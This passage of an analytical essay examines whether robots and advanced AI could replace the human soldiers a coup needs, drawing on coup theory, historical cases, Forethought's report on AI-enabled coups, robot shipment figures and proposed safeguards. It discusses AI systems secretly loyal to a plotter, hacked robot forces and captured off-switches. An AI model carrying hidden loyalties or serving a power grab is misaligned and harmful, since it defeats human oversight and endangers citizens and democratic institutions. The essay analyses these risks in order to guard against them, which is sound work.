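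How an army stores and controls its robots affects what an observer can learn from seeing them. If five brigades each kept their own robots, and everyone knew that only a brigade's commander could release them, robots from all five would show that five commanders had taken part. The same number of robots from one central unit would show much less about how many commanders were involved.

Some plotters hardly need soldiers in the street to show that the army has agreed. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* points out that Thailand's coup of May 2014 involved no tanks. The army chief, Prayuth Chan-ocha, announced it on television with the heads of the navy, the air force and the police beside him. Soldiers were already in Bangkok under martial law, but the commanders' joint appearance was better evidence that the armed forces had agreed than more vehicles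 would have been. In a coup like that, robots could take over some of the guarding without weakening this evidence. A captain or colonel without allies at the top has a greater need for other units to appear in public, and robots would be a worse substitute for them.

### If control of the machines decides the fight

A good objection is that visible soldiers would not be needed in an army where robots do most of the fighting and everyone knows that whoever controls them can defeat any battalion. An officer in that army would only need to know who controlled the robots, not how many colleagues had agreed to the coup, and robots on the square would be evidence of that control. They might be better evidence than soldiers, because soldiers can change sides overnight.

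*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models a coup that succeeds if $A \geq \theta$, where $A$ is the share of possible participants who join and $\theta$ is the strength of the government. Nobody knows $\theta$ exactly, so each person makes a private estimate and joins if the government looks weak enough.

If $\theta$ is above 1, the coup fails even if everyone joins. If it is between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on how many people join, so expectations about what others will do matter. If it is 0 or below, the coup succeeds even if nobody else joins. Plotters who controlled a decisive robot force would have lowered $\theta$ to 0 and would no longer need to persuade undecided officers of anything.

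In late 2026, no army was close to replacing its infantry with robots. Even Ukraine still needed infantry to hold ground. Control of robots is easier to lose than control of a regiment's rifles, because a ministry or a satellite company may be able to cut the link. An officer who knows this has a reason to wait before taking sides. He also can't tell by looking at a robot whether the government has regained control of it.

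However, Singh's own theory makes the argument stronger than these facts suggest. Officers act on what they expect. If most of them came to believe the robots were unbeatable, and assumed their colleagues did too, they might give in to a force they could have defeated.

### Cases that strain the theory

Singh's theory has less experimental support than its popularity might suggest. Baker and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Heinemann found only limited support for the predictions of models like theirs. A 2021 study by Helland and colleagues found that people's behaviour often fits a simpler account, in which they think only a step or two ahead about what others will do. Officers might reason the same way. An officer who doesn't ask how many commanders are behind 200 robots may see only 200 guns, in which case robots would persuade him about as well as soldiers.

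Orbach accepts much of the theory but doubts that it applies everywhere. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, which leaves out several important coups in Europe and Asia. In the German plot of July 1944, officers wavered while the conspirators assured them that the whole army had joined. When the conspirators failed to seize the radio stations and Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler was alive, even people who had supported the plot deserted it. Orbach argues that ideology had set the conditions for success beforehand, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler.

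In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders, and occupied a large area for days. For the first few hours the soldiers' presence seems to have worked much as Singh would predict, and some undecided officers considered joining. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the rebellion down. No general could openly defy him, and the rebels' soldiers began to leave. The emperor's order was much stronger evidence of what the army might do than the presence of the soldiers was.

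Turkey's plotters in 2016 had tanks in the streets and briefly controlled a state broadcaster. They also tried to force the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, to join them, but he refused and other generals fought back, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed*. Orbach concludes from the failure that one broadcast can no longer make a coup look settled, but Akar's refusal also fits Singh's findings on rank.

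Physical facts can also change expectations. Matthews found a link between capturing the leader and success. This could be because a captured leader can't give orders, as the battle theory suggests, or because other officers take the capture as a sign that the coup is winning.

### Arms, command and proximity

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) also treats a coup as a coordination problem, but only among a small elite. In its model, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity. Numbers alone add nothing, so an unarmed crowd does not amount to a coup. The 17 enlisted men who took power in Liberia in 1980 fit the model well, since they were armed and had reached the president.

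Capozza also offers a different explanation for why some groups succeed more often. Plotters choose when to act, and they move as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of hanging. If one group will act at 30 percent odds and another waits for 75 percent, their success rates will be about 30 and 75 percent. The success rate then depends more on how much risk the plotters accept than on the government they attack. If senior officers have more to lose and so wait for better odds, this could explain the gap between elite and other officers even if they are equally convincing.

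In the worked game, an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses only 2. Capozza assumes that winners purge losers, which gives undecided officers a reason to act early. If the officer lost 10 instead, the threshold for joining would fall from 71 percent to 45. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, but only up to a point, because few people want to serve a junta that may turn on them next. If joining the winning side also had a payoff of −5, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

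Robots could supply arms, and proximity if they were already near the palace, but not command over people who have not yet chosen a side. If Capozza is right that numbers add nothing, plotters would lose little by replacing a hundred privates with machines, as long as the same commanders took part. The worked game supports the same conclusion, because the officer in it counts commanders rather than rifles. He would notice if robots replaced whole battalions and their commanders, since he would have fewer commanders' decisions to judge by.

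### Faked soldiers

Instead of using soldiers or robots, plotters could try to fake footage of a coup. In December 2025 an AI-generated news report of a coup in France drew more than 12 million views on Facebook. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African leader had written to him in alarm. No French unit is known to have acted on the report. The video fooled some people far away, but people in central Paris could see for themselves that no coup was taking place.

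Officers in a capital can check a video by phoning the barracks of the unit it shows or asking someone who lives on the street. This might take minutes for a unit in the same city and hours for one in a distant province, and cutting the phones would slow the checks down. A fake might still delay a few commanders at an important moment.

Once exposed, the fake video would hurt the plotters, because officers would reasonably ask why anyone with real battalions would need to fake them. In the worked game, a fake video is more likely to come from a failing plot, so it should lower the officer's estimate.

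Even if nobody uses a fake, the possibility of one makes genuine footage less convincing. If a video is equally likely to appear whether or not the troops exist, an officer who sees it should not change his estimate of whether they do. Orbach expects both sides in future coups to try to make the other's news look fake. A government could cast doubt on real footage of mutinous soldiers for long enough to keep wavering units in their barracks. Soldiers standing in a square in front of thousands of witnesses are much harder to dismiss.

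## How many trusted people robots could replace

If undecided officers judge a coup by how many commanders have joined it, robots are a poor way to win those officers over. Sufficiently advanced machines might make it unnecessary to win anyone over. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made that case in April 2025, in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. Their argument about armed forces has four premises:

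1. A coup needs human soldiers to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could control robots that fully replace those soldiers.
3. The robots could answer to one person.
4. Robots need to replace only part of an army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

If all four are true, one person could carry out a coup without any human support.

Davidson and his colleagues described AI far more capable than that of 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could run robots able to do any soldier's job. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. They also wrote that military systems at the time were not autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Evidence from late 2026 therefore can't refute the argument, but it can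 show which premises are already true.

### Soldiers who might refuse

Good evidence supports the premise that coups need soldiers. Every coup attempt with a known headcount involved armed people at the scene, from 17 in Liberia to more than 8,000 in Turkey.

Forethought adds that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson says a US head of state would find it very hard to get the military's active help. If he is right, robots threaten mature democracies most, because soldiers' reluctance protects them more than it protects a country whose army has already joined several coups.

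Soldiers can only refuse a coup they recognise, though, and many of those sent out in Seoul and Istanbul did not know the plan.

### A soldier's whole job

No robot available in late 2026 can fully replace a soldier. Battlefield robots can do few of the tasks a coup requires, and they come closest to meeting its needs when someone is willing to use them to shoot at a crowd.

Forethought replies that automation could come quickly. It expects AI systems to produce new weapons very fast once they can do military research themselves, and rivalry between countries to push armies into using those weapons before the safeguards are ready. Progress since April 2025 supports part of this. AI systems have become much better at hacking, one of the skills Forethought named, but physical skills have improved less. A humanoid robot that lifted a 15-kilogram mannequin in 2026 was still following movements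 planned in advance. AI could speed up the design of better robot hands, but someone would still have to build them, test them on people who physically resist, and equip an army with them. That would probably take years, though fewer than without AI.

### Obedience to one person

Forethought describes four ways a robot force could end up serving one person. A leader could openly have it built to follow their orders, a developer could secretly give it a hidden loyalty, a hacker could take it over, or someone could quietly build a private robot army. All but the last require the state's military to have deployed autonomous robots first.

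Most robots now in use are remotely operated. Anyone using them to seize power would have to win over the operators and keep the mechanics and the satellite company working. The strongest objection to applying the argument to today's machines is therefore that anyone who replaced trusted people with them would have to trust these other people instead.

The strength of this objection depends on what those people know. Mechanics and phone engineers may not know that they are supporting a coup, but an operator ordered to fire on a parliament's guards can see what is happening. Robots could reduce the number of people who must knowingly decide whether to take part, even if the same number worked on the operation.

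Hidden loyalties are further off. Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant one in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. It expects this to change once an executive can order AI systems to do that work.

### The battalions that stood aside

A few battalions have been enough only when the rest of the army stayed out. Davidson accepts this, and his argument depends on it. In the interview, he uses Singh's theory to explain how a tenth of the military could win by storming the important buildings and claiming wide support.

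In the armies of 2026, the units that would have to stand aside are made up of people. If those people saw 200 robots run from one control room, they would learn only what one commander had chosen. A few robot battalions therefore might not get other units to stand aside, even though a few human battalions have.

In an automated army, a plotter might not have to bluff anyone. Davidson suggests that it would be enough if 10 percent of the AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Engineers might have good reasons to build in that passivity, since a robot that can't tell who the lawful president is seems safer if it stays where it is.

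### The Korean attempt with 2026 machines

South Korea's martial law of December 2024, which involved over 4,700 soldiers and police, gives a way to put rough numbers on all this.

| Group | Share of the total | What a machine could do alone | What a distant operator could do | What only people there could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police closing off the Assembly | 68% | Watch the fence, compare faces with a list | Rule on who may pass, give orders by loudspeaker | Push back a crowd, pull someone off the fence |
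| Soldiers sent to seal and clear parliament | 19% | Very little | Watch entrances, threaten to fire | Drag out lawmakers |
| Other soldiers, including arrest squads and headquarters staff | 13% | Search camera records for a target | Watch a server room | Make arrests, carry off servers |

Machines could not have taken over any group's whole job. The calculation below uses guessed percentages and is an illustration, not a forecast. In the low case, machines replace a tenth of the police, a twentieth of the soldiers at parliament and nobody else. In the high case, they replace half of the police, 30 percent of the soldiers at parliament and a fifth of the others.

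The robots would need crews. The crew for a single night might be a tenth to a half of the number of people the robots replaced, based on the earlier estimate for twelve robot guard posts.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Police replaced, of 3,200 | 320 | 1,600 |
| Soldiers at parliament replaced, of 900 | 45 | 270 |
| Other soldiers replaced, of 600 | 0 | 120 |
| Total replaced | 365 | 1,990 |
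| Crew added | About 180 | About 200 |
| Net reduction | About 180 (4%) | About 1,790 (38%) |

The result depends most on the share of police that robots are assumed to be able to replace. Raising that share alone from a tenth to a half lifts the low estimate from 4 to 17.5 percent. Using the high values for the soldiers instead lifts it to about 8 percent, and using the smallest crew lifts it to 7 percent. Half is probably too high for the police, because parked buses and a fence were already doing the part of their work that needs no people.

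Even on the high estimate of how many people robots could replace, the plotters would have needed about 2,900. Most of those replaced would have come from jobs where the plotters were not short of people. The plotters lacked soldiers to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and robots could have done almost none of that work.

Robots would also have made little difference to the number of people who had to keep the secret. The eight to 44 people who may have known the plan beforehand were mostly commanders and planners, or agents chosen to seize officials. A robot force would still have needed a commander, who might have had to know the plan.

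A 38 percent cut could matter much more to a small plot than to a large one. At the 1 percent risk per person assumed earlier, replacing 19 people in a plot of 50 would raise the chance that nobody refuses or talks from about 60 to about 73 percent. Cutting a plot from 4,700 people to 2,900 would leave that chance practically zero, so a plot that large has to be able to survive refusals.

### Junior officers, leaders and suppliers

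Robots give junior plotters more firepower. A captain who commands a platoon of armed robots could threaten a guard post that once needed a company of infantry. Junior officers' plots are also small, so each person a robot replaces matters more. But a captain controls only a few machines, and the ministry may be able to cut their communication links. Robots also can't replace the senior officers he lacks, whose presence would persuade the rest of the army.

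A sitting leader gains more, because the leader can deploy robots through lawful channels. Operators, mechanics and phone companies would get their orders from the usual office, and many would have no reason to question them. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. Forethought imagines a case in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first.

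Yoon Suk Yeol had that kind of authority in 2024 and still failed, partly because officers in the normal chain of command delayed or refused. A leader would still need most of those officers with the machines of 2026, but might need few of them with fully autonomous robots.

Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. But a company that supplies today's military robots could stop them more easily than it could command them. SpaceX's satellite service has shown how much an army can depend on something its supplier can switch off. To use the robots, the supplier would have to get past the operators steering them and the mechanics standing next to them, and it would still have no authority over the police or the ministries. Those obstacles shrink as software takes over the steering.

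A leader and a willing supplier would be more dangerous together than either alone. The leader would bring legal authority, and the supplier could keep the machines running after others tried to shut them down.

### How many robots there are

Counts of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC found nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The highest figure, over 40,000 from China, comes from the head of an industry body cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The counts may differ partly because definitions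 of a humanoid vary, and some machines sold as humanoids have wheels.

Every count shows rapid growth. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments of humanoid robots in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. If the industry body is right, China had shipped four fifths of the 50,000 by the end of June.

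Very few of these robots could hold on to a prisoner. The Chinese company Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), and more than 11,000 of them were its G1 model. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms, roughly as much as an eleven-year-old child.

Cost is a small obstacle by comparison. Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at about $16,000, so a thousand would cost about $16 million. At Forethought's rough figure of $18 an hour, running a thousand humanoids for 24 hours would cost $432,000. A head of state or a rich company could easily afford that.

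### Military orders

Ukraine buys more military ground robots than any other country is known to buy. It ordered more than 22,000 in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. The Ukrainian business site Delo.ua reported that this was almost twice the total for all of 2025. Griessel (2026) writes in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* that the army may receive 50,000 in 2026, including robots from other sources.

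Other armies are well behind. The US Defense Department committed more than $115 million to ground robot programmes in 2026, UNITED24 Media reports. In June the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, worth nearly $20 million, and it intends to use them in air defence (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). France ordered another 5,000 short-range surveillance systems from Harmattan AI (Singsit, 2026, *France orders 5,000 additional Sonora ISR systems from Harmattan AI*).

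None of these orders is for a machine that does a soldier's whole job. They matter more for the vehicles, trained operators and supply contracts they leave an army with. If better software arrived, an army that already owned 50,000 robots might be able to upgrade some of them, whereas an army with none would have to build them first.

### One command for American drones

The United States is also changing who is in charge of its drones. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the department's leadership, as Williams (2026) describes in *Under new management*. On 30 September he announced a larger step, a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

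The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating by 1 October 2027. These deadlines come from a 30 November memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Creating such a command requires legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass any, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

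The stated purpose is to get cheap drones to the troops faster, a reasonable aim for an army that has watched the war in Ukraine. The risk of a coup depends mainly on who could order the drones to act, especially inside the United States. The milestones Vincent lists cover appointments, career paths and purchasing powers, but not who could give such orders.

If one headquarters held the release codes for most of the drones, a president would need the agreement of fewer officers. But the plan could also keep control divided. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said each of the armed services will set up its own component command. If drones stayed under separate services in daily use, several commanders could still refuse.

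### Dividing control

Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. One way is to give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let the robots act as one large force but require several senior people to approve any order to it, perhaps with a court able to veto the order.

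Requiring several people to approve an order works as a check only if some of them are willing to refuse. If three officers each have an independent 20 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 49 percent. If the leader picks all three for loyalty and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal falls to about 6 percent.

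Armies have good reason to dislike extra approvals, because an enemy attack may leave no time for them. Requiring them could also hold back loyal commanders who needed robots to defend the government against a coup.

Creating a separate force can be risky. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that dividing a state's armed forces into rival organisations makes coups less likely to succeed, but that setting up a new rival can provoke a coup attempt. Officers who lose their drones to another command might similarly resent it. Leaving control of the drones with existing units would avoid that problem.

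### Several suppliers

Buying from several companies limits what one disloyal supplier could do. In August 2026, Ukraine began buying ground robots to its defence ministry's own specifications, with no maker allowed to supply more than half of any class (Mukhina 2026, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*). It may well have done so for ordinary commercial reasons.

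A ceiling of half would allow 11,000 of 22,000 robots, which is high if a few battalions can be enough. Several makers may also depend on the same satellite service or AI model, in which case one company could still affect all of their robots. Forethought therefore recommends using AI from several independent developers as well as hardware from several factories.

Griessel reports that Ukraine's robots are difficult to operate at scale because manufacturers haven't standardised them. A ministry may be able to ease this by requiring every manufacturer to use the same batteries and controls. But a single flaw could disable more of the robots if they have more in common.

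Having several suppliers also does little against a sitting leader, who can give lawful-looking orders to all of them.

### Machines that refuse

Forethought wants autonomous military systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. It also suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would then deal with an armed uprising at home. Neither rule would help much with remotely operated robots, because the operator is the one who has to refuse.

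The Korean case shows how hard it would be for a robot to judge legality in time. A court took more than a year to convict Yoon of insurrection, but a robot sent to the Assembly's gates that night would have had to decide within minutes whether orders from its lawful commanders were legal. Forethought admits that it isn't clear how an AI system should read the law when authorities contradict each other, and that a leader could use AI to write a persuasive legal justification.

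A rule against firing on citizens is easier for a machine to apply, but it would not stop robots from doing other tasks a coup requires, such as blocking a doorway.

Commanders may not accept robots that can refuse orders. A robot that wrongly refused an order in a war could get people killed, and the army would then have reason to remove whatever caused the refusal. Refusal may also not be enough to stop a coup. In Davidson's example, the coup succeeds even though 90 percent of the robots do nothing, so preventing it would require some of them to act against the plotters. Letting robots decide when to do that is a much larger step than training them to refuse orders.

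Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI misbehaves. It would let a government stop robots that had turned against it. But plotters who captured the switch could disable the robots defending the government, and a sitting leader might control the switch from the start.
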